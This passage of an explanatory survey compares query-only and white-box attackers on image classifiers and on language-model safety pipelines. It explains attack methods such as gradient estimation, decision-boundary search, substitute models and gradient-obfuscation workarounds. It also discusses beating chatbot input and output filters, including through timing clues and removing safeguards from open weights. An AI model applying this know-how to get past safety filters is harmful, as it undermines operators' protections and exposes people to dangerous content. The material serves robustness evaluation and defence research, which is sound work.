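# How defences of AI models hold up against query-only attackers and against white-box attackers

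## What do query-only and white-box attackers know?

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Researchers showed in 2013 that a deliberate change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make an accurate image-recognition model give the wrong answer. Similarly, the right wording can get a language model to give dangerous instructions even though its developer trained it to refuse. Developers have tried many defences, and how well a defence works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A query-only attacker can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, while a white-box attacker can also see the model's internal numbers. A defence that stops a query-only attacker may fail completely against a white-box attacker.

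### An image classifier and a chatbot

A marketplace website that bans firearms might screen every photograph its sellers upload with a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image x, the classifier computes a score for every class, which works as a probability, and returns the class with the highest score. Real services such as Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image classifier that customers reach over the web, work in much the same way. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

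The classifier's architecture is the number, type and order of its layers. Its weights are the numbers, often many millions of them, that are set during training and determine its answer. A seller who wants to list a rifle needs a photograph that still shows a rifle to buyers but that the classifier puts in another class. Such a photograph is an adversarial example, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x and for which the classifier's answer differs from the true label.

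The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. Under the most common measure of distance, ℓ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard choice is ε = 0.031, or about 8 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The two images look the same when the changes are that small.

A seller who has the weights can calculate which changes to make. A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the image rises. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, and a single calculation through the network and back gives the rate for every one. The seller moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value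 back within that limit, and repeats. This method, called projected gradient descent, is the standard white-box attack on images.

A chatbot needs a different kind of screening. Its operator may place one filter before the language model to check prompts and another after it to check answers. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard pipeline of this kind, in which the input filter gives the prompt a harm score between 0 and 1 and the output filter does the same for the model's answer. The user receives the answer only if both scores fall below their thresholds.

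A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the system to give content its safeguards should refuse, and it is universal if it works across many requests. McKenzie and colleagues judge the answer against the attacker's original question rather than the disguised version, because a spy story doesn't help someone who wanted a recipe for a nerve agent.

Jailbreaks have no natural ε, or limit on how much the attacker may change the input. An attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the answer is still useful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about malware, where the attacker may change a program a great deal as long as it still does its damage. The paper also concedes that ε-limited changes are a poor match for real threats to image classifiers. It argues that they are still worth studying because the limit is precise and a model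 that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### What can be secret

Researchers have used "white-box" and "black-box" to mean slightly different things, so Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, and any randomness the system uses when it answers. The attacker might know the random values themselves or only the distribution they are drawn from. If the weights are secret, it also matters whether the attacker can send queries and what type of output comes back. The table compares three attackers on these items and adds a last row for the power to alter the system.

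| | Query-only attacker | White-box attacker | Attacker with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Often known | Known | Known |
| Weights | Secret | Known | Known |
| Training algorithm and data | Perhaps known in part | Perhaps known | Perhaps known |
| Test-time randomness | Distribution at most | Distribution, but not the values drawn | Under the attacker's control |
| Queries to the defender's system | Allowed, within limits | Allowed, but needed mainly for the final attempt | Unnecessary |
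| Output | Scores, a label or one bit | Every internal value of the model | Every internal value of the model |
| Power to change the system | None | None | Full |

Query-only attackers, whom most of the literature calls black-box attackers, differ greatly in how much feedback they receive. With score feedback, they see numbers such as the probability of each class or of each possible next word, so they can tell that a change to the input has helped before the model's answer changes. With label feedback, they see only the chosen class or the finished text. One-bit feedback gives them even less information. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who learns only whether a filter flagged the query in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*.

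*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 query-only attacks on image classifiers and found large differences in their assumptions. Some assume the attacker cannot test inputs on the target model beforehand, like a malware author who cannot test a file on the victim's scanner. Others assume unlimited testing, which is possible when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read.

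An attacker may also have images similar to those the target was trained on. The attacker can then train a substitute model, use its gradients to compute an adversarial example, and send that example to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it requires no queries to the target beforehand.

Definitions of a white-box attacker differ mainly in whether they include knowledge of the training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts it as part of full knowledge. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, treat access to the training data as a separate kind of access. This difference matters little here, because computing a gradient takes only the architecture and the weights.

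The difference between a white-box attacker and an attacker with a copy matters much more. Both know the weights, but the white-box attacker still has to get an input past a system the defender runs. A seller who steals the marketplace's classifier can delete half its layers at home, but the website will still screen photographs with the original, so the stolen file is useful to the seller only for planning.

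Someone who wants weapon instructions from a language model needs only the answer, which a private copy of the model can produce. They might steal the copy or get it from an open-weight release, in which the developer lets anyone download the weights. They can then run the model without the filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling such external safeguards as trivial. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer has no query log that would reveal any of this.

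NIST lists "model control", the ability to modify a model's parameters, as a capability separate from knowledge. Casper and colleagues make a related distinction for outside auditors. Under what they call "de facto white-box access", an auditor may run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

The same attacker can have white-box access to one model and query-only access to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

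### Attacking a system with several parts

The marketplace classifier is a single model, so an attacker either sees inside it or doesn't. A chatbot with two filters has three components, and an attacker may see inside some but not others. McKenzie and colleagues sort attackers on such systems using a two-axis grid.

The first axis is opacity. A component is black-box if the attacker sees only its decision or the text it outputs, and white-box if the attacker can read its scores and compute gradients through it.

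The other axis, separability, describes how far the attacker can deal with the components one at a time:

- In a separable pipeline the attacker can run each component alone. Some companies sell access to a moderation filter as a product in its own right, which comes close to this.
- In a semi-separable pipeline every query has to go through the whole system, but the attacker can tell which component blocked it. The clue may be a fixed refusal message that only the filter produces, or a reply that arrives too fast for the language model to have run.
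- In an inseparable pipeline the attacker sees only that the request failed.

Separability helps an attacker because a refusal can have several causes. In an inseparable pipeline, the attacker can't tell whether the input filter blocked the request, the model refused it, or the output filter caught the answer, and so doesn't know which of these to work on. In a semi-separable pipeline, the attacker can solve one problem at a time, which is how McKenzie and colleagues built their attack. Even when developers intend a pipeline to be inseparable, its response times may show a query-only attacker which component blocked the request.

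McKenzie and colleagues include the fully separable case in their grid because an attacker may have that kind of access to a similar pipeline, develop an attack there, and then use it on the real one. They point out that an attacker with this access to the real pipeline would have no need to defeat its filters, since they could run the language model alone.

### Why the design should not be the secret

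Cryptographers had to decide what to keep secret long before machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because a key is short and its owner can change it in a moment, whereas a design passes through many hands and takes a long time to replace.

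Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and conclude that a defence should not rely on its algorithm staying secret, even against a query-only attacker. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing evaluation should at least give the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, as well as query access. Carlini and colleagues still allow a defender to keep something secret, but only if queries reveal nothing about it and the defender can efficiently generate a new secret if the old one leaks.

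Random numbers drawn anew for each query pass both tests, but a fixed secret vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the actual output and recover the vector.

Weights make a poor key by the same tests. Replacing them means training again, which is slow and expensive for a large model, and a research field called model extraction studies how to rebuild a model's weights or behaviour from its answers. Keeping the weights secret can still make an attack harder.

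### Why security carries over in one direction only

Carlini and colleagues state the relation between the two attackers in one line: robustness in the white-box setting implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the other way around. The argument is short. Fix the system, the attacker's goal and the perturbation budget. Whatever a query-only attacker does, the white-box attacker can do as well, by running the same inputs through the known weights, reading the answers, and ignoring the gradient. So if R is the share of inputs on which the best possible attack fails, then

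R(white-box) ≤ R(query-only).

The reverse fails because a model can contain errors that are hard to find from outside. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with a budget of about 0.031 generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps. Query-only attacks often take orders of magnitude more, and over 100,000 queries is not unusual. If the marketplace closed any account after 10,000 uploads, it might well stop a seller who needs 100,000. It would not stop a seller with the stolen weights, who can search for the same errors at home and upload one photograph.

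The inequality compares attackers on the same system, so it does not apply to an attacker with a copy, who may change the system first. It also concerns the best possible attacks, while experiments can only try attacks that someone has thought of. In practice, a query-only attack sometimes beats a gradient-based one. Since the white-box attacker could have used the same query-only attack, such a result means that the gradient-based attack was a bad one, often because the defence had made the gradient unreliable without removing the model's errors. Athalye and colleagues found gradients of this kind in seven of the nine defences they examined.

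### How to tell whether a defence survives

The usual measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. If one attack fools the classifier on 50 of 100 photographs and another fools it on the other 50, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone. But an attacker who tries both can fool it on every photograph, so robust accuracy is zero.

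Random testing cannot replace testing against an attacker, who deliberately searches for the rare cases where a system fails. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which the attack succeeds within its stated budget. The same attack can have very different rates depending on whether they count attempts or requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the rate is 5% when counted by attempt, but with 40 attempts at each request it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, when counted by request.

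The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker may send to the defender's system. A real service can enforce one through rate limits and prices, and Suya and colleagues add that attackers may hold back to avoid suspicion. The defender can't control how much computing power the attacker uses, however. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on it, because a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, take the same view of language models, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

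These figures mean little unless the attack was adaptive, that is, designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of language models in this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, which Nasr and colleagues blame on the common practice of testing against fixed lists of old jailbreaks or generic attacks that use little computing power.

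A defence survives if the stated attacker fails within a stated budget. For the marketplace, a complete claim might be that the classifier keeps 60% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an adaptive attacker with label feedback and 10,000 queries. That attacker would refute the claim by fooling the classifier on half the photographs with 9,000 queries and changes no larger than 0.031. A successful attack at ε = 0.1 would reveal something useful about the classifier but would not refute the claim, which only covers changes up to 0.031.

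## How does an attacker find errors from answers alone?

A marketplace seller without the classifier's weights has to upload test images and use the answers to work out how to alter a rifle photograph so that the classifier mislabels it. They can estimate the gradient from scores, try random changes and keep the ones that help, search along the border between two labels, or train a similar model and attack that instead. The number of queries needed can range from one to more than a million, depending on the method.

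### The white-box baseline

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the white-box attack introduced earlier, repeats one rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number in the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, and Π brings the result back within the budget ε.

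Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) ran this attack on an undefended network that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The network got 95.2% of the ordinary test images right, 32.7% after one large step along the signs of the gradient, and 3.5% after 20 smaller steps. The budget was again 8 brightness levels, or ε = 0.031.

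Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the starting point made little difference to the final loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

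f(x) = w·x + b

Suppose a positive score means "firearm" and a negative one means "allowed". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, in no obvious pattern, and that the rifle photograph scores 0.4.

The gradient of f is w, so the white-box attacker gets it from one calculation. They change each pixel value by ε, lowering those with a positive weight and raising those with a negative weight. No other change within the budget lowers the score more. Leaving aside pixels already close to black or white, the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.031 × 30.72, or about 0.95. The photograph now scores −0.55 and the classifier allows it.

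Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because the helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel out. An attacker who tried random patterns would therefore practically never get the photograph through.

With score feedback, an attacker can measure the weights. They raise one pixel value by a small amount h, read the score, lower the same value by h, and read the score again:

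∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ stands for a change to the i-th number alone. Two queries for each of 3,072 numbers makes 6,144 queries, after which the attacker knows exactly what the white-box attacker knew from one gradient. (A linear classifier has the same slope on both sides, so 3,073 queries would actually do. On a real network the two-sided version is more accurate because it cancels much of the error from curvature.)

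This becomes impractical for larger images. Ilyas and colleagues point out that one gradient would take 536,406 queries at 299 by 299 pixels, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. The attacker draws n patterns of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, adds each to the image and subtracts it, and compares the two scores:

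ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. The sum weights each pattern by how much it raises the score, so a pattern that lowers the score gets a negative weight. The estimate ĝ is right on average, but with few patterns it can be far off.

The linear classifier shows how much precision the attacker gives up. The table gives the approximate result of one full-size step that uses the sign of each number in the estimate.

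| How the attacker gets the gradient | Score queries | Pixel values moved the right way | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random patterns | 50 | 54% | 0.07 |
| 300 random patterns | 600 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 1,250 random patterns | 2,500 | 74% | 0.45 |
| 3,072 random patterns | 6,144 | 84% | 0.65 |
| One pixel value at a time | 6,144 | 100% | 0.95 |
| From the weights | 0 | 100% | 0.95 |

The rifle photograph needs a fall of 0.4, so 2,500 queries are enough even though a quarter of the pixel values move the wrong way. Over most of this range, the fall grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so each further gain in precision takes more queries than the last. Random patterns are a poor way to get the exact gradient, but they are useful because an attack seldom needs it.

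On a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so it makes sense to take many small steps using rough estimates of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy images per estimate. On a 299-by-299 image, an estimate from so few is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but on average it points slightly in the right direction, so progress accumulates over many steps.

They tested the attack on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with ε = 0.05. For each of 1,000 images they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network choose it, which is harder than causing just any error. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

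When the network returned only its top class and that class's score, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. When it returned only the label, the success rate was 90% on 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Without a score to work from, the attacker added slight random noise to the image 50 times and counted how often the network still chose the intended wrong class. The count tends to be higher when the image is further over the border into that class, because the noise is less likely to push it back. Each count takes 50 queries, and each gradient estimate needs 50 counts, or 2,500 queries.

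Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai, which sells image recognition over the web, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels.

Google Cloud Vision, the service they attacked, returned scores for only some classes, so they started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in a photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels throughout. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

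### Searching at random

An attacker can also find errors without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a random part of the image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it reduces the gap between the score of the true class and the highest score of any other class.

The attack uses the whole perturbation budget from the start. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour value is either ε above or ε below the original. Then, at each step, it picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to either ε above or ε below the original. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 7 by 7 pixels on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and later squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

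Squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely fills more filter positions than any other shape. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, Square needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for an otherwise similar search that changed scattered pixels independently.

In the linear example, an attacker could try both settings for each pixel value in turn and find the best perturbation in about 3,073 queries. If neighbouring weights tended to have the same sign, the attacker could choose the settings for dozens of pixel values at once by testing one square of the image.

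With ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, Square failed on 0.3% of images on Inception v3 and on none of those tested on ResNet-50. The median number of queries was 24 on Inception v3 and 11 on ResNet-50. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 11,550 for NES, because Square could produce any wrong answer, while NES had to produce a particular one. A fairer comparison is with Bandits, a later gradient-estimation attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran under the same conditions as Square. On Inception v3, Bandits needed 957 queries on average and Square needed 197.

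### Walking along the border between two labels

Square and NES rely on small changes in the score. If the marketplace returns only "firearm" or "allowed", nearly every small change to the rifle photograph gets the answer "firearm", so the seller cannot tell which changes lowered the score.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got round this by starting at the other end. Their Boundary Attack begins with an image that the classifier already puts in another class, such as pure noise, and brings it closer to the photograph without letting the label change back. At each step, the attacker:

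1. takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph;
2. takes a smaller step towards the photograph;
3. queries the classifier, and undoes the move if the label has changed back.

If the border is nearly straight at the scale of the steps, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found changes nearly as small as those from DeepFool, a white-box attack that looks for the nearest border. DeepFool ran the network forwards about 7 times and backwards, to get gradients, 37 times, while the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries to reach the point where it stopped improving. Brendel and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to find changes too small to notice.

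They also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. The attack worked on the samples they show, but most samples needed larger changes than those used against the ImageNet networks, and in some the noise was slightly visible.

Much of the waste comes from the moves that the Boundary Attack undoes, since it learns nothing from them. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those answers too. Their attack first finds a point on the border by binary search: it tries the midpoint between the original photograph and a wrongly classified image, keeps the half that contains the border, and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the gap about a million times. From that point it sends out B short probes in random directions u₁ to u_B and averages them:

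ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

where δ is the length of a probe and φ is +1 if the classifier gets the probe wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average points roughly straight across the border, away from the correct label. The attack takes a step that way, halving it if necessary until the image is still on the wrong side, and then uses another binary search to return to the border at a point closer to the photograph. The first round uses 100 probes and later rounds use more.

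On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within 8 brightness levels of the original. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match this. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries. After 5,000, it was 0.017, well below the ε of 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. Forcing a particular wrong class was much harder, and the median change was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. *ADBA* (2024) reported outperforming four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models by comparing pairs of directions at an estimated distance from the border.

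On the linear classifier, an attacker who is exactly on the border can use 2,500 one-bit answers to move about 76% of the pixel values the right way. That is slightly better than the 74% from 2,500 score queries in the table, where the second query of each pair gives no new information about a linear model. Having only labels is therefore not much of a handicap at the border. The extra queries that a label-only attack needs go into reaching the border and staying on it.

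A deep network's border curves, so the attacker has to find it and measure its direction again after every move, whereas one good estimate is enough for a linear classifier, whose border is flat. The binary search also never lands exactly on the border. If the probes are shorter than the remaining gap, the model gives them all the same label and their average doesn't show the border's direction, so Chen and colleagues match the length of the probes to the error of the search. Attacks on the filters around language models can follow a border in a similar way, by changing text instead of pixels.

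### Training a substitute

All the methods so far need new queries for every photograph. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues instead used their queries to train a substitute model, which they could then attack with gradients as often as they liked.

To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, the attacker might start with ten images of each digit, get the target's labels for them, and train a substitute on the results. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to make a new image from each old one, shifted in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest. The target labels the new images, and the attacker trains the substitute again on the larger set. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new images with random noise, but substitutes trained on those did not learn.

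The set doubles every round, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n·2^ρ queries. With 100 images and six rounds, that is 6,400 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) slows the growth by doubling the set for only the first σ rounds and then adding a fixed number of images, κ, in each later round, which takes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With the same 100 images and six rounds, if the doubling stops after three rounds and each later round adds 400 images, the total is 2,000.

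The substitute only needs borders in roughly the same places as the target's, which is easier than rebuilding the target's weights. Papernot and colleagues found that the number and size of the substitute's layers made little difference.

The researchers tested the attack on models hosted by three companies. MetaMind's deep network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's model 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the companies' systems had trained all three models for the researchers' own accounts, on small datasets such as handwritten digits. Larger services can be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the adversarial examples transferred with the intended wrong class.

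In that Clarifai attack, the attackers prepared their images without querying the target, because they used models already trained on ImageNet. Mahmood, Gurevin and van Dijk (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, call an attack "pure" if the attacker trains the substitute on the original data and labels, without querying the target.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Suppose the seller trains their own linear classifier, and 75% of its 3,072 weights have the same sign as the marketplace classifier's. The best attack on the seller's classifier then moves three-quarters of the pixel values in the direction that lowers the marketplace's score and a quarter in the direction that raises it. The score falls by half the maximum, or about 0.48, and the photograph gets through. If only 50% of the signs matched, as with unrelated classifiers, the attack would be no better than random noise.

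Deep networks trained on the same task seem to agree in this way. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits twice, from different random starting weights, and compared the two gradients for the same image. These gradients were somewhat correlated, while gradients for unrelated images were not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on one undefended network cut the accuracy of a separately trained copy from 92.7% to 6.6%, and that of a wider network from 95.2% to 10.9%. Mądry and colleagues chose similar networks because they expected attacks to transfer especially well between them. A seller who doesn't know how the marketplace trained its classifier should expect attacks to transfer less well.

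*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists about ten theories of why models agree. One is that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Models trained on similar photographs learn to use the same patterns, so an attack that disturbs these patterns affects all the models.

Some of Djilani and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They ran Ghost, a transfer attack, against an undefended ResNet-50 with two substitutes of the same design. An ordinarily trained substitute gave a success rate of 49.36%. One trained to resist adversarial examples, which should rely less on faint patterns, gave 17.95%. Against Swin-L, a target also trained to resist attacks, the order was reversed, with 0.53% for the ordinary substitute and 8.16% for the resistant one. So it matters whether the substitute was trained in a similar way to the target,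 and the seller may not know how the target was trained.

Djilani and colleagues also provide the most recent comparison of these attacks under the same conditions. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and limited changes to 4 brightness levels per pixel, or about 0.016, which is less than a third of what the NES and Square tests allowed. Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the undefended ResNet-50. LGV, which attacks many slightly different versions of one substitute, did best, succeeding 90% of the time without feedback from the target. TREMBA and BASES, which combine substitutes with queries, succeeded 90% and 81% of the time. All 13 attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples.

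### What the defender sees

Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote. At that rate, the median NES attack would take over six minutes with scores and 25 hours with labels only. Throughout the attack, the service would receive slightly different versions of the same picture, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it could treat such a stream as fraud.

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker does all the searching on their own machine. The marketplace receives one upload, which looks like an ordinary photograph and resembles nothing the seller has sent before. If the attack fails, the seller can try again with a different photograph, and at Ghost's success rate of 49% this would take about two uploads on average. A seller who trains the substitute on the marketplace's answers must send thousands of queries, but they can send them weeks earlier from another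 account, and none of those images has to show a rifle.

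## Does hiding the gradient stop either attacker?

A white-box attacker on an image classifier usually follows the gradient, so a defender might try to make the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "obfuscated" when a defence makes it missing, random or misleading. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to resist white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

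### How a gradient goes missing, and how attackers get it back

**Shattered gradients** arise when some step in the computation has no useful slope. Suppose the marketplace rounds every pixel value to the nearest sixteenth before passing it to the linear classifier from the previous section. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in.

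Rounding leaves the classifier's errors in place, though. A change of 0.031 is about half a rounding step, so it pushes about half of the pixel values to the next step, and each of those moves by about twice the attacker's change. The score still falls by about 0.95, so the rifle photograph, which started at 0.4, gets past the classifier.

To find that change, the attacker runs the image through the real system, rounding included, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g is the awkward step and f is the rest of the classifier, then

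∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

This works because g(x) is close to x. If a step changes its input more drastically, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly, again only when calculating the gradient. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective, and it failed completely against one defence.

Rounding doesn't stop a query-only attacker either. Raising one pixel value by a full sixteenth moves its rounded value by exactly one step, which changes the score. The attacker can still recover all the weights with about 3,073 queries.

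**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use random numbers, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The white-box attacker doesn't know which numbers the defender will draw, but does know their distribution, and can average the gradient over many draws at home. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and it relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

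∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

where t is the random change to the image and E is the average over all such changes.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from very long computations, because each step multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold. Defences that clean an image by running a network on it repeatedly have this effect. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. BPDA can work here too.

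### What was left of the seven defences

The table gives the accuracy remaining after these attacks. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.031, except for input transformations and Defense-GAN, which used a different measure of distance.

| Defence | How it works | Kind of gradient | Test images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
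| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
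| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one that a generator network can make | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 55% |

The researchers who proposed random resizing reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to bring accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws per step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning.

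Defense-GAN held up best, but partly by accident. Its generator can produce adversarial examples, and a perfect search for the nearest image it can produce would return these unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and alters them, so the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients trained the network on adversarial examples. One kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either defence.

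### When the weaker attacker does better

Thermometer encoding showed a warning sign before anyone broke it. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack built for it, but adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%.

So the true figure was at most 67%, and the white-box test had been too weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% the same kind of training achieves without thermometer encoding. The encoding had made the model less robust, because it had trained against a weak attack.

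Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same problem:

- One large step along the gradient does better than many small ones.
- Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing every defence with at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, one that uses only labels, and one transfer attack. They also suggest comparing results image by image, since an average can hide cases where the query-only attack alone succeeds.

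A defence can pass this check and still be weak. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that randomised models were the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed. If a defence's randomness defeats both the query-only attack and a careless gradient attack, neither result looks suspicious.

### Nine defences against an attacker with a substitute

Mahmood and colleagues attacked nine defences without using their weights or gradients. Researchers had previously tested these defences mainly against white-box attackers. Most of the nine transform the image before classifying it, combine several networks, or do both. One, k-Winner-Take-All, builds gradient obfuscation into the network itself by using an activation function whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly.

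In Mahmood and colleagues' study, the attacker trains a substitute on the defended model's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did, but starts with some or all of the original training images. The substitute therefore imitates both the defence and the classifier behind it. Mahmood and colleagues ran six gradient attacks on this substitute.

Mahmood and colleagues measured each defence by how many more adversarial examples it classified correctly than an undefended network did under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points against every attack. k-Winner-Take-All did about as well as no defence, or slightly worse, as one would expect given that the attacker never needed its gradient.

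The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 could both reject an image as suspicious:

- Buffer Zones, which accepts an image only if several differently prepared classifiers agree on it, gained 66.7 points against the strongest attack. It lost about 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images.
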